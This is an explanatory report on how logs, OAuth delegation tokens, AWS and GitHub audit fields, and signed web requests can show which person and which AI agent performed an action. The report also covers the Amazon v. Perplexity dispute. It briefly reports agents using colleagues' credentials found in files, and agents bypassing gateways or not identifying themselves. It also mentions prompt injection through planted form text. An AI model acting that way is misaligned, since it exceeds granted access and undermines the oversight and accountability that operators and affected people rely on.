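B2's perfect recall is less impressive than it looks, because recall ignores events that a method wrongly includes. A method that put every event into one group would also score 1. Mishra and Sharad note that the usual methods group unrelated events together, but don't report precision, the share of each group that belongs there. B2's ambiguity is the same at the median and the 95th percentile for each kind of work, which would fit a few very large groups.

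B0's ambiguity score of 1 presumably means that only one assignment is left after an investigator accepts B0's rule that each trace is a delegation. It can't mean that only one assignment fits the logs, because the paper proves that even five events and two delegations allow 30. An investigator who saw only the score could easily treat a wrong answer as certain.

The paper's text also differs from its table in two places. It attributes the ambiguity of 10,856 to B0 and the recall of 0.79 to B2, while the table gives both to B1. The table is more plausible on the first point, because every delegation in W2 formed a single connected trace, and grouping by trace ought to work well there. Mishra and Sharad designed W2 to show how sub-agents break up the record, but the connected traces mean this didn't happen in their simulation. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about that danger.

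With the gateway, ambiguity and recall are both 1. This is a result of the design rather than an experimental finding, because the gateway records the delegation that the search looks for. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge this and say they aimed to measure how badly the other methods fail. The correct answers also came from gateway records, and only about 80% of tool calls in the simulation went through the gateway, so the perfect score covers only those calls.

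### What does the gateway cost?

Mishra and Sharad measured the added storage and delay by running the same three kinds of work with real tool calls on a small local system. They ran each kind 50 times, producing about 70,000 events. The extra fields increased the average log entry from 341 to 588 bytes. The gateway typically added 0.01 milliseconds to a call, and 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. They expect both the added storage and the delay to be greater in a large deployment.

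With the identifier, searches took about as long to run as before but were much simpler to write. To answer a typical question without it, an analyst needed 5 to 14 steps, such as matching user names between two tools or removing duplicate retries. The identifier reduced this to 1 to 3 steps. Mishra and Sharad counted the steps themselves and did not time any analysts. It is still believable that the identifier reduces the number of steps, because most of them are only needed to guess the identifier when it is missing.

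The delay is tiny compared with the time a language model takes to choose an action. Storage may matter more to a company that logs millions of actions a day. Routing every tool through the gateway is probably a larger burden than either, but the experiment doesn't measure it.

### What the identifier leaves unanswered

The gateway records only what passes through it. If Dana wrote Friday's email by hand in a browser, the gateway would have no entry for it. But unless the company had blocked every other way for the assistant to send email, the missing entry would not be evidence that Dana sent it, because the assistant might have bypassed the gateway.

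Someone with legitimate access could also split the work across several delegations so that each looks harmless. In Mishra and Sharad's example, an insider opens ten delegations that each read one sensitive document, and an eleventh that shares them outside the company. The gateway still ties all eleven to the same person, so an investigator can search by person. So many short delegations would also be unusual. All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the gateway or its records, which need separate protection.

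An identifier also can't show what the principal wanted. If the planted text on the support form caused Friday's email, the gateway would still file the email under Monday's request, because the assistant used that request's authority. Mishra and Sharad treat intent as a separate problem. The records can reveal a change in the resources an agent uses under a delegation. In one of their examples, a user asks for a summary of the quarter's sales. The agent reads the sales figures and searches the customer database, then opens a table of employees' pay and shares a detailed breakdown in a widely read Slack channel. With all four actions under one identifier, a simple rule could flag the pay table and the sharing, since nobody had widened the agent's authority in between. The flag would not show whether the cause was an attacker, a careless request or the agent's own poor judgement. Mishra and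 Sharad only sketch the rule and do not test how often it would raise false alarms.

One company's gateway is not enough when agents deal with other organisations. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's agent. To get a refund, the user has to show which of the three agents went wrong, but each organisation has only its own logs.

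Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each party keep its own records and pass shared identifiers along with each request. They note that the existing web standard for passing trace numbers would need extending to carry identity, delegation and authorisation. In their sample format, the record of an action refers to the record of the user's prompt, so Dana's two jobs would stay separate even in an outside service's log. Other records would show when an agent passed on authority and when someone widened or withdrew it.

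Sharing identifiers reduces privacy, because an identifier that lets an investigator follow Dana's request across five services also lets those services link Dana's activity. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting it so that only certain auditors can read it. They also acknowledge that their design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened.

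No common standard is close. In May, Kühlewind asked the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes standards such as OAuth, for a meeting to set up a working group on the problem (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The request was marked as declined on July 6. The two researchers updated their draft in September, but it remains an individual proposal. Until services agree on something like it, a company can track delegations inside its own gateway but will mostly lose track of them when an agent's request reaches someone else's system.

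## How can a system record the person and the agent separately?

On Friday the email provider recorded Dana as the sender and, at best, listed the assistant as the application that made the request. The log could be clearer if the assistant's token explicitly identified the assistant as acting for Dana. OAuth has had a standard way to do this since 2020, and some large services have built their own.

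### Delegation and impersonation

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues distinguish two ways for a program to use someone else's authority in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. In impersonation, the program gets a token that identifies only the user, so a service that receives it cannot tell the program from the user. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity and the token identifies both parties. Dana has granted authority in either case, and both tokens can carry the same permissions, but only the delegation token lets the service see that a program is acting for Dana and record both identities in its log.

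A delegation token for Friday's email might look like the JSON Web Token below. In this common format, the issuer usually signs the contents so that nobody can change them unnoticed.

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "company-mail",
  "exp": 1796356800,
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "renewal-assistant" }
}
```

Each line is a claim. The token comes from the company's login server (`iss`), is meant for its email service (`aud`), and allows sending mail (`scope`) until 4:00 on Friday (`exp`, in seconds since the start of 1970). Dana is the subject (`sub`), the person the assistant is working for. The actor claim (`act`) identifies the assistant as the party doing the work, and without it this would be an impersonation token.

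### Getting the token

Suppose Dana's employer runs its own authorization server, and its email service accepts that server's tokens. The assistant could get the token above through token exchange, in which a program trades tokens it already holds for a new one:

1. The harness holds a token that represents Dana, called the subject token. It can include a `may_act` claim, which lists the assistant as a party allowed to act for Dana.
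2. The harness also holds a token that represents the assistant, called the actor token.
3. It sends both to the authorization server and asks for a token that can send mail at the email service.
4. The server validates both tokens and checks whether this assistant may act for Dana. The `may_act` claim can settle this.
5. The server issues a new token, with Dana as the subject and the assistant as the actor.
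6. The harness attaches the new token to its request, and the email service can log both names.

The actor token is optional, but Jones and colleagues note that a request without one cannot produce a delegation token. Even with one, the authorization server's policy determines whether the new token identifies both parties. A company could therefore use token exchange everywhere and still have logs that show only Dana. The standard also lets each company decide whether its server authenticates the program that asks for the exchange. If the server doesn't, anyone who steals Dana's token may be able to exchange it for other tokens.

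With made-up field names, the email service's log line for Friday would change like this:

| Field | Impersonation token | Delegation token |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Friday, 3:00 | Friday, 3:00 |
| Event | Send | Send |
| On behalf of | dana@example.com | dana@example.com |
| Actor | blank | renewal-assistant |

The entry on the right helps Dana if she is telling the truth, because it shows that the message went out under the assistant's credential. It also makes a false denial harder, because the actor field would be blank if she had typed the email in her usual mail program. She could still falsely blame the assistant if she were able to use its credential herself, for instance if it was stored in a file on her laptop.

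A blank actor field is much weaker evidence, because an assistant that works through Dana's signed-in browser would leave the field blank too. Even a filled-in field doesn't show whether Dana asked for the prices to go out, or whether the assistant was working on Monday's renewals or Tuesday's price list. Telling the two jobs apart still requires a delegation identifier.

Gmail's log already lists an OAuth client ID for the assistant, which shows which application asked for the token. The mail program on Dana's phone can have a client ID too. The actor claim adds that this party was acting for Dana, but neither the ID nor the claim shows that the party is an AI agent. In one of Jones and colleagues' examples, the actor appears to be a human administrator. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposed addition to OAuth, notes that existing standards have no consistent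 way to classify actors. For now, the email service needs its own list of which actors are agents.

### Adding a sub-agent

Now suppose the assistant leaves the writing and sending to a sub-agent, email-writer. The assistant calls email-writer with a token that identifies Dana as the subject and the assistant as the actor. Email-writer sends this token and its own actor token to the authorization server, and gets back a token for the email service with these claims:

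```json
{
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "email-writer",
    "act": { "sub": "renewal-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and earlier actors are nested inside it. If the email service logs the whole claim, an investigator can see that email-writer sent Friday's message for Dana and that the job came through the renewal assistant.

A valid signature proves that the company's authorization server listed these two agents in this order. If the server authenticated email-writer, the token is also good evidence that email-writer requested it. The evidence about the renewal assistant is weaker. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that the server writes the actor claim without cryptographic confirmation from the agent that passed the work on. Inside one company this may not matter much, because the same people run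 the server and both agents. If two companies run the agents, the renewal assistant's operator could deny having handed over the job, and the claim alone would not disprove the denial.

As Liu and colleagues note, the nested claim identifies each actor but not the constraints that applied at each step. If the renewal assistant had given email-writer permission to email only existing customers, for example, an investigator could not tell from the claim whether email-writer had exceeded that limit.

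A short chain also doesn't prove that few agents were involved. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, say that the standard allows nested actors but sets no common rules for preserving or validating the chain from one exchange to the next, so one server might keep every earlier actor while another keeps only the latest. In June, Liu and colleagues published a draft that adds a new claim for the chain of delegation, and Prasad and colleagues published one with six profiles that differ in how much of the chain they disclose. Both drafts would fill these gaps, but neither is a standard.

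Even a complete chain is mainly useful to investigators, because Jones and colleagues require a service to ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request. The email service can apply a rule to email-writer, but it must not refuse a message because the renewal assistant came earlier in the chain.

### How AWS marks calls from agents

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, marks the route a request took instead of naming the agent that made it. Many agents call outside tools and data sources through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The program that offers the tools is an MCP server. AWS runs several MCP servers and says one of them can call more than 15,000 AWS functions.

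Suppose a developer at Dana's company lets a coding agent use their AWS role, which can read and delete files in the company's cloud storage. The agent asks the managed MCP server to delete a file. The server authenticates the request, adds two labels and forwards it to the storage service under the developer's role. The storage service then checks the company's policies and allows or refuses the deletion.

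The labels, which AWS calls context keys, are `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, which is true for any call through a managed MCP server, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`, which contains that server's name. A company can use them to give the agent fewer powers than the developer has, even though both use the same role. This policy statement stops deletions that come through a managed server:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
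  "Condition": { "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" } },
  "Action": "s3:DeleteObject",
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

When the developer deletes a file directly, the key is absent and the statement has no effect. The agent can't remove the key to get around the rule, because AWS adds it after the request has left the agent.

Rules can also go wrong when the keys are missing. AWS introduced the keys with a sample rule that blocks operations on EKS, its service for running Kubernetes, unless the server name is that of the EKS tool server. In AWS's policy language, a "not equal" test succeeds when the value is missing, so the rule would also block a developer who uses EKS directly. Another AWS guide includes a safer version, which applies only to calls made through a managed MCP server.

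CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, also records the route. The right-hand column below follows AWS's sample entry for an agent reading a file. The middle column has made-up values for comparison.

| Field | Developer reads the file directly | Agent reads it through the managed server |
|---|---|---|
| Role and session | DeveloperRole/developer-session | DeveloperRole/developer-session |
| eventName | GetObject | GetObject |
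| invokedBy | absent | aws-mcp.amazonaws.com |
| sourceIPAddress | 198.51.100.7 | aws-mcp.amazonaws.com |
| userAgent | aws-cli | aws-mcp.amazonaws.com |

An investigator can easily tell these two entries apart, but only if the company has turned on CloudTrail's data event logging. Calls forwarded by AWS's MCP servers count as data events, which CloudTrail doesn't record by default. Without that setting, the agent's reads would be missing from the log.

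The entry also doesn't identify the agent. If the developer runs two agents through the same server, their entries contain the same values. According to AWS, CloudTrail's separate record of the call to the MCP server also includes a session ID, an exact copy of the parameters the agent sent, and the result. If the developer connected the agent by signing in through OAuth, another label links the calls to that sign-in session. Combining the two records should usually show which session read the file.

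If an agent uses the developer's credentials without going through a managed MCP server, its calls don't carry this mark. Policies that depend on the keys then don't apply, and the calls look like the developer's own in the record. AWS therefore advises companies to limit the permissions of the underlying role, which apply however a call is made, and to restrict which tools an agent has.

Companies that run their own MCP servers can add a similar label, called a session tag, when the server takes on a role. AWS cautions that the server's code sets this tag, so it is only as trustworthy as the code. The tag appears in the log entry that records the server taking on the role, and an investigator has to use the session name to match that entry to later calls.

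### How GitHub credits both the user and the agent

GitHub's approach for Copilot, its own coding agent, is closer to an actor claim because the log identifies both the person and the agent. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes four main fields, shown here with made-up values for a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code).

| Field | What it records | Value |
|---|---|---|
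| action | What the agent did | pull_request.create |
| actor_is_agent | Whether the actor is an AI agent | true |
| agent_session_id | The agent session that produced the event | session-20418 |
| user | The person who initiated the event | dev-sam |

The second field gives this information directly, which neither the actor claim nor AWS's keys do. If Sam gives Copilot several jobs and starts a separate session for each, the session ID distinguishes them much as a delegation identifier would, though a job that runs over several sessions would have several IDs. The ID appears only in events from an agent session.

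Both names also appear outside the audit log. Copilot opens pull requests under its own identity, and GitHub lists the person who started the work as a co-committer. A reviewer can therefore see that an agent wrote the change and who asked for it, without an administrator having to search the log.

It can be hard to tell who asked for an action. In GitHub's example, one person files an issue, a written description of a problem, and another assigns it to Copilot, so it is unclear which of them gave the instruction. GitHub has the agent work with the permissions of the user who initiated the interaction, and lets only people who can change the project's code assign issues to Copilot. The person who wrote the issue may then have shaped the result without appearing in the `user` field, like the customer who planted a line in Dana's support form. GitHub reduces this risk by showing Copilot comments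 only from people who can change the code, and by trying to remove hidden text.

Owners of a GitHub enterprise account can view agent activity for the last 180 days. If a dispute starts seven months after a change, they will need a copy they saved earlier. *Can your security platform show who the agent was acting on behalf*, a guide by the security company Cantina, says that GitHub recommends sending the log to a separate monitoring system for longer storage. The guide also says that the log leaves out prompts that users send to Copilot on their own machines, so it could show that Sam started such a session but not what Sam asked for. GitHub is previewing a stream of Copilot requests and responses for some enterprise customers, which would supply part of the missing text, but the stream cuts off records that exceed one megabyte.

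None of this helps with the developer from the earlier example who gave an outside assistant a personal GitHub token.

### Giving each agent an identity of its own

An actor claim is only as reliable as the server's check of the renewal assistant's identity. Engineers can already identify running software, which they call a workload, separately from the people who use it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating agents as workloads and giving each exactly one identifier. The draft builds on standards including SPIFFE, a widely used scheme whose identifiers combine an organisation's name with a path, as in example.com/renewal-assistant.

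The assistant needs a credential to prove that the identifier belongs to it. In the proposed arrangement, a provisioning system first checks facts about the software, such as where it is running and whether its code is the expected version. The system then issues a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key, and replaces the credential automatically before it expires. When the assistant contacts the authorization server, it proves that it holds the key. Kasselman and colleagues reject static API keys because they don't convey an identity and work for anyone who has a copy. They also require the harness to keep all credentials away from the language model, so that a prompt injection can't make the model reveal them.

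A workload identity doesn't show whom the agent is working for. One renewal assistant might serve every account manager in Dana's company, so the access token has to identify Dana as well. Kasselman and colleagues put Dana in the `sub` claim, as Jones and colleagues do, but put the agent in `client_id`. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* describes a custom set-up that puts the agent in `sub` and the user in a claim named `onBehalfOf`. Each version identifies both, but a service that logs only `sub` would record Dana under the first two and the assistant under AWS's. The inconsistent actor claims that McGuinness complains about are therefore a practical problem for anybody comparing logs from several services.

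For agents that work directly on AWS, the same guidance recommends a dedicated role for each type of agent, with a name that identifies it as an agent role. It warns against sharing one account among several agents, which was the problem with the "team-devops-bot" account described earlier. It also recommends a company-wide rule that stops agents from taking on roles meant for people, so that an agent can't start under its own name and continue under a person's.

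Kasselman and colleagues also set a minimum for audit logs. Each log must record the agent's identifier, the user or system it acts for, the resource, the requested action, whether it was allowed, the time, and an ID that links related requests. It must also record any risk assessment that influenced the decision and any later withdrawal of access. Nobody should be able to alter the records without leaving a trace. A log that met these requirements would identify Dana and the assistant separately on Friday, but it wouldn't have to include the wording of Dana's request.

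The draft's rule on approvals could help with that. If the assistant shows Dana an email and she clicks "approve" in the chat window, the click doesn't count as authorisation by itself. The approval has to go through the authorization server, for example by a prompt on Dana's phone. The server would then have a record of Dana's approval that doesn't depend on the harness.

The latest version of Kasselman and colleagues' proposal under its original name, draft-klrc-aiagent-auth-03, dates from July 6. Kasselman and colleagues work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. The July version was meant to be informational, so it would have given guidance on combining existing standards without creating a new one. The Internet Engineering Task Force's working group on workload identity has since adopted the proposal, and the original draft's page now lists draft-ietf-wimse-aims as its replacement.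 Adoption means that the group has agreed to work towards an official document based on the text, which may still change a good deal.

### Broad permissions and lost names

A separate identity would not have stopped the assistant from emailing the prices on Friday, because the scope of the delegation token shown earlier allowed it to send any mail. Surapani and colleagues point out more generally that a well-identified agent can misuse valid authority if that authority is too broad. A company worried about leaked prices would probably benefit more from narrower permissions than from a better log.

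But a service can't easily give an agent narrower permissions than its user if it can't tell the two apart. AWS's rule against deletions works only because the request carries a mark that distinguishes the agent from the user. The standard lets a service take the current actor into account, so the email service could likewise let Dana send anything but hold the assistant's messages to outside addresses for approval. GitHub gives Copilot its own name and also limits its permissions, so it can propose changes but can't commit them directly to a project's main branch.

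Broad access can also make attribution unreliable, even when the agent has a separate identity. An agent with a carefully managed identity could still use a colleague's credential that it finds in a file, as some agents did in Lim and Neo's tests. Keeping people's credentials out of the agent's reach therefore helps attribution and limits damage.

Losing the actor field on the way to a later service is the harder problem, because the company may not control that service. Kasselman and colleagues say that a tool should exchange the agent's token for a new one rather than forward it to the services behind the tool, since forwarding makes theft easier. The agent's name can be lost at each exchange. The user's name can get lost too, as in the chains of agents that Surapani and colleagues describe.

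Older services may not accept the richer tokens. South suggests putting a gateway in front of them that reads the agent's token and swaps it for the simple API key the service expects. The agent can then use the old service, but the service's log will show only the key. The token identifies both the person and the agent, so the company can recover both names if the gateway logs them and the two logs share a request ID. If the logs share only a timestamp, the company can't reliably match entries for a busy service.

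Cantina says the link to the user often disappears when an agent moves between systems, though it gives no figures and sells a product to address the problem. The risk is plausible because many steps depend on optional features, so the user's name may be missing only because a service along the way dropped it.

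## Should agents have to identify themselves to outside services?

Dana's employer can choose which tokens its own email service accepts and what that service logs, but it has no such control over an online shop. Suppose Dana asks a shopping assistant to order a printer from a shop that has no arrangement with the company that runs the assistant. The shop receives only web requests. If nothing in them identifies the assistant, the shop's log will show that Dana ordered a printer, and the shop won't be able to check if Dana later complains that the assistant picked the wrong one.

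If the assistant had to identify itself, the shop might want to know whether software is operating the browser, which company runs the software, or whom the software is working for. The most developed proposal would identify only the company.

### How an agent can sign its requests

Browsers already describe themselves to websites in a line of text called the user-agent string, but any program can send any string. Web Bot Auth, a project at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), adds a cryptographic signature that a website can check. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the general design, and a version of the IETF draft defines where the keys go and how a website finds them. Dana's order would work roughly like this:

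1. The operator creates a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures and the public key checks them.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
3. When the assistant requests a page from the shop, the operator's software signs parts of the request with the private key. It can also include the time of signing, an expiry time, the key's ID and a random number that it uses only once.
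4. The software adds a header called Signature-Agent, which tells the shop where to find the directory.
5. The shop fetches the public key, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature. The expiry time and the random number help it to reject an old request that somebody has copied and sent again.
6. If the signature is valid, the shop knows that the sender controlled a key listed on the operator's website. It can then serve the request, limit it or refuse it.

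An operator may publish more about its agent. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a standard file that gives the agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate, and keys.

None of this identifies Dana. The operator can use one private key for all its customers, so the signature on Dana's order shows only that the operator sent it. If the shop keeps the signed request and a copy of the public key, it has good evidence against an operator that denies sending the order, but no new evidence against Dana. The shop already knew whose account placed the order, and the signature doesn't show whether Dana asked for this printer. To show that, the shop would need something like a signed purchase mandate.

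The project's origins help explain the gap. The first drafts, which Meunier (2025) announced, described a way to authenticate crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for search engines and AI companies. A crawler works for the company that runs it, so identifying the operator also identifies the principal. But a shopping assistant works for a principal other than its operator, and the operator's signature does not identify that principal.

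Signing is also awkward when the agent runs on the user's computer. If every copy of a browser contained the operator's private key, anyone who downloaded the browser could try to extract the key and sign requests with it. The operator could keep the key on its own servers and sign each request there, but this would slow the agent down and reveal every page it visits to the operator. Or each copy of the browser could have its own key, but that key would identify that user's browser to every site it visited.

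### Recognising agents that don't identify themselves

The proposal is still a draft and signing is voluntary, so websites also have to deal with agents that don't sign. Arkose Labs, which sells bot detection, has a product that sorts traffic into three groups, two of them for good agents. "Self-disclosing good agents" publish the internet addresses they use and sign their requests, so a website can verify them. "Non-disclosing good agents" don't, so the product has to recognise them by what they do. The company says intent is "not inferred from identity, but determined by behavior".

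Services that use behaviour to identify agents can make mistakes. *Identifying Agentic Automation*, by Akamai, another security vendor, describes agents that move the mouse straight to a target and often pause for two to three seconds between movements. Akamai's model, trained on such patterns, also flagged some people, mostly those who opened a page, clicked one link and left. Harmless agents can also look dangerous. In October, Arkose Labs reported that nearly 97% of "Instinct" sessions, apparently the traffic of one AI agent, looked adversarial, although it linked none of them to an attack.

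A signature would at least identify the agent's operator to the website, but signing also makes the agent easier to block.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The best-known legal dispute over agent identification centres on blocking. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent called the Assistant. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes an opinion in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains how the Assistant works. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. The user's own computer contacts Amazon, as it would if the user were shopping without the Assistant.

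Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, reports that before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify the Assistant and block it. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person. Amazon alleged in its complaint that Perplexity falsely labelled the agent's activity as coming from Google Chrome, so that the agent "covertly poses as a human customer".

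The Chrome label is weaker evidence of deception than it sounds. In *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, on the blog Educated Guesswork, Eric Rescorla, who used to work at Mozilla, explains that browser makers copy each other's identification strings because many websites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's own string contains "Mozilla" and "Safari". Comet also uses the same underlying software as Chrome.

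This explains why the browser might present itself as Chrome, but not why the Assistant has no label of its own when it is clicking. A fixed "Comet" string wouldn't have solved the problem either, because it would also have labeled people shopping by hand in Comet. To distinguish the Assistant from human shoppers, Comet would have to change what it sends whenever the Assistant takes over.

Perplexity replied publicly that an assistant acting under a user's direction has that user's permissions, according to TechCrunch's *Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing*. Payments Dive quotes Perplexity's complaint that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor". In court, Perplexity argued that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

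Dana can give an assistant only the rights that Dana has, so the argument about inherited permissions fails if the shop never agreed to let customers send software in their place. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney, the first to rule in the case, took this view and temporarily barred Comet's agent from Amazon customers' accounts. Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). About a week later, the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold while Perplexity appealed (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

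On August 4, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against hacking, applies to someone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that the judges took "accesses" to mean a person entering a computer system. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The user had accessed Amazon with the tool's help, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken this law. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

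The ruling doesn't give agents a right to go unidentified. The judges limited it to the meaning of "access" on the facts before them, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. They added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon's terms already require agents to identify themselves.

The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling, arguing that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. But if the user accessed the site, the user may also have broken its rules. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on the decision alongside McCarthy, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. Dana could be held responsible for an assistant's failure to identify itself, even though only the operator can change what the assistant sends.

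Goldman also expects courts to look more closely at what the provider does, because a provider that does enough may become the legally relevant actor. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning relied on users acting through their own computers, so it would apply less well to an agent that ran on the provider's machines and contacted the shop from there.

On September 10, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and that it relies on contract law rather than hacking law. The dispute has therefore shifted towards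 what Amazon's customers agreed to.

Amazon had begun blocking another agent, Meta's Muse, the evening before. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use a password without seeing it. Amazon could recognise and block at least some of Muse's traffic without Muse's cooperation, so an agent that does not identify itself has only limited protection against being blocked.

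An Amazon spokesperson told reporters that shopping agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Accountability supports only the first of these demands. A shop may want to know which software placed an order in case of a dispute, but it doesn't need the power to block that software. Amazon has security reasons for wanting that power, because a prompt injection could make an agent misuse a customer's account. It also has commercial reasons. Rescorla points out that an agent can ignore the sponsored products Amazon shows shoppers, and Amazon has its own shopping bot. As long as services block agents that identify themselves, honest operators will lose customers to operators that don't identify theirs.

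### The privacy objection

Identification can also harm the person behind the agent. This came up at IETF 127 in November 2026. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) discusses the meeting from a digital identity specialist's point of view. The IETF had declined Kühlewind's request for a meeting on Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability in July, but in November it held a "Birds of a Feather" session on the topic, a format it uses to discuss a problem before deciding whether to set up a working group.

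The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), the May version of the design behind that session, would let an auditor reconstruct "the full chain from user intent to execution". Such a record would contain much more about Dana than an ordinary web log does.

Flanagan gives the example of a traveller whose visits to several airline websites reveal little. The traveller might, however, ask an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company in the transaction needs all of that information, but a traceability scheme could let someone piece it together. Flanagan adds that some people use agents because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, so even an agent's presence could reveal something sensitive.

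How much an identifier exposes a user depends on what it identifies. In another discussion at IETF 127, the groups working on OAuth and workload identity jointly considered the difference between a piece of software and a particular instance of it. Suppose Dana takes that trip, and the agent visits the websites of a clinic, an airline and a recruiter. The table uses made-up values to show what each website might receive under different schemes.

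| What the agent sends | Clinic | Airline | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's shared signature | TravelBot Inc. | TravelBot Inc. | TravelBot Inc. |
| Operator and a fixed ID for Dana's agent | TravelBot Inc., agent 5521 | TravelBot Inc., agent 5521 | TravelBot Inc., agent 5521 |
| Operator and a different ID for each site | TravelBot Inc., agent c81 | TravelBot Inc., agent a07 | TravelBot Inc., agent r39 |

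With the fixed ID, the airline, the clinic and the recruiter could compare records and tell that the same person visited all three. If Dana gave the airline a name, the other two could learn it. Web companies already track people across sites, but a signed identifier would be more reliable than most of their current techniques, and Dana couldn't remove it by clearing cookies.

Flanagan doesn't reject identification, and thinks the strongest reason for it is to work out who is liable when an agent overspends or discloses something confidential. Other reasons include blocking malicious traffic and serving agents more efficiently. Each purpose requires different information, and some may not require an identity. For example, a service can check that an agent has authority to do something without learning who granted it.

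### Could a service learn less and still hold someone accountable?

The simplest compromise is to identify only the operator, as Web Bot Auth does. A shop would know whom to contact about a bad order, and Dana would be hidden among the operator's other customers. This protection depends on the operator's size. If Dana ran a home-made agent and published its key on a personal website, the agent's signature would identify Dana to every service it used. Requiring signatures could therefore push people who care about privacy towards large companies, which see a great deal of what their users' agents do. Comet's Assistant, for example, sends screenshots to Perplexity.

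If an agent identifies only its operator, the shop also has to rely on that company's records. If the operator deletes its session logs after 30 days and Dana disputes the order after 60, the shop can tell from the signature which company's software placed the order, but not why.

A stronger version would reveal the user only in a dispute. The operator would attach a different reference to each order, like the IDs in the last row of the table, and keep a private list matching references to customers. The shop couldn't use the references to track Dana across the web. If it had a genuine complaint, it could give the operator the reference and ask it to look up the customer.

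This works much like a car's number plate, except that a private company runs the register and may have a stake in the outcome of a dispute. In the printer dispute, the shop might be entitled to its money from Dana if she asked for that model, or from the operator if the assistant chose it by mistake. The operator would supply the evidence and would benefit from blaming Dana, so the scheme protects her much less from the operator than from the websites she visits. Kühlewind and Birkholz's suggestion of encrypting identifiers so that only certain auditors can read them would help, if the auditor were independent of both companies. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a dispute, and a court order or a data breach could expose the whole register.

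A third approach gives the service the fact it needs instead of an identity. If a shop sells something only to adults, then under the IETF's *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), a trusted issuer would check Dana's date of birth and send the shop a signed "yes" with an expiry date. The shop would never see the date of birth, and the issuer would tie the answer to a random number from the shop so that nobody could reuse the answer elsewhere. The same method could confirm that an account has enough money without disclosing the balance.

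This works only if the shop trusts the issuer. The IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that when an agent from one organisation calls a tool at another, the two organisations generally have no agreement about whose word to accept. A signed "yes" also doesn't establish who should pay for the wrong printer. It suits decisions about whether to allow an action, but a shop that expects disputes would also need a reference that somebody can trace later.

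The case for requiring agents to identify themselves is much stronger when they place orders than when they read public pages. An agent reading public pages can do little harm that would require tracing who was responsible, and its user may have good reasons to stay anonymous. When an agent places an order, the shop usually has the customer's name and address already, so a signature from the agent's operator reveals little more about the customer and gives the shop another party to hold responsible. A rule limited to purchases, messages and account changes would cover most of the disputes that matter. The rule would probably also need to stop large shops from using signatures to block competitors' agents, or operators would still have a good reason not to sign.

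## What evidence could settle a dispute over who acted?

Suppose another customer hears about the prices in Friday's email and complains. Dana says the assistant sent them without her knowledge, and her employer has to decide whether to believe her.

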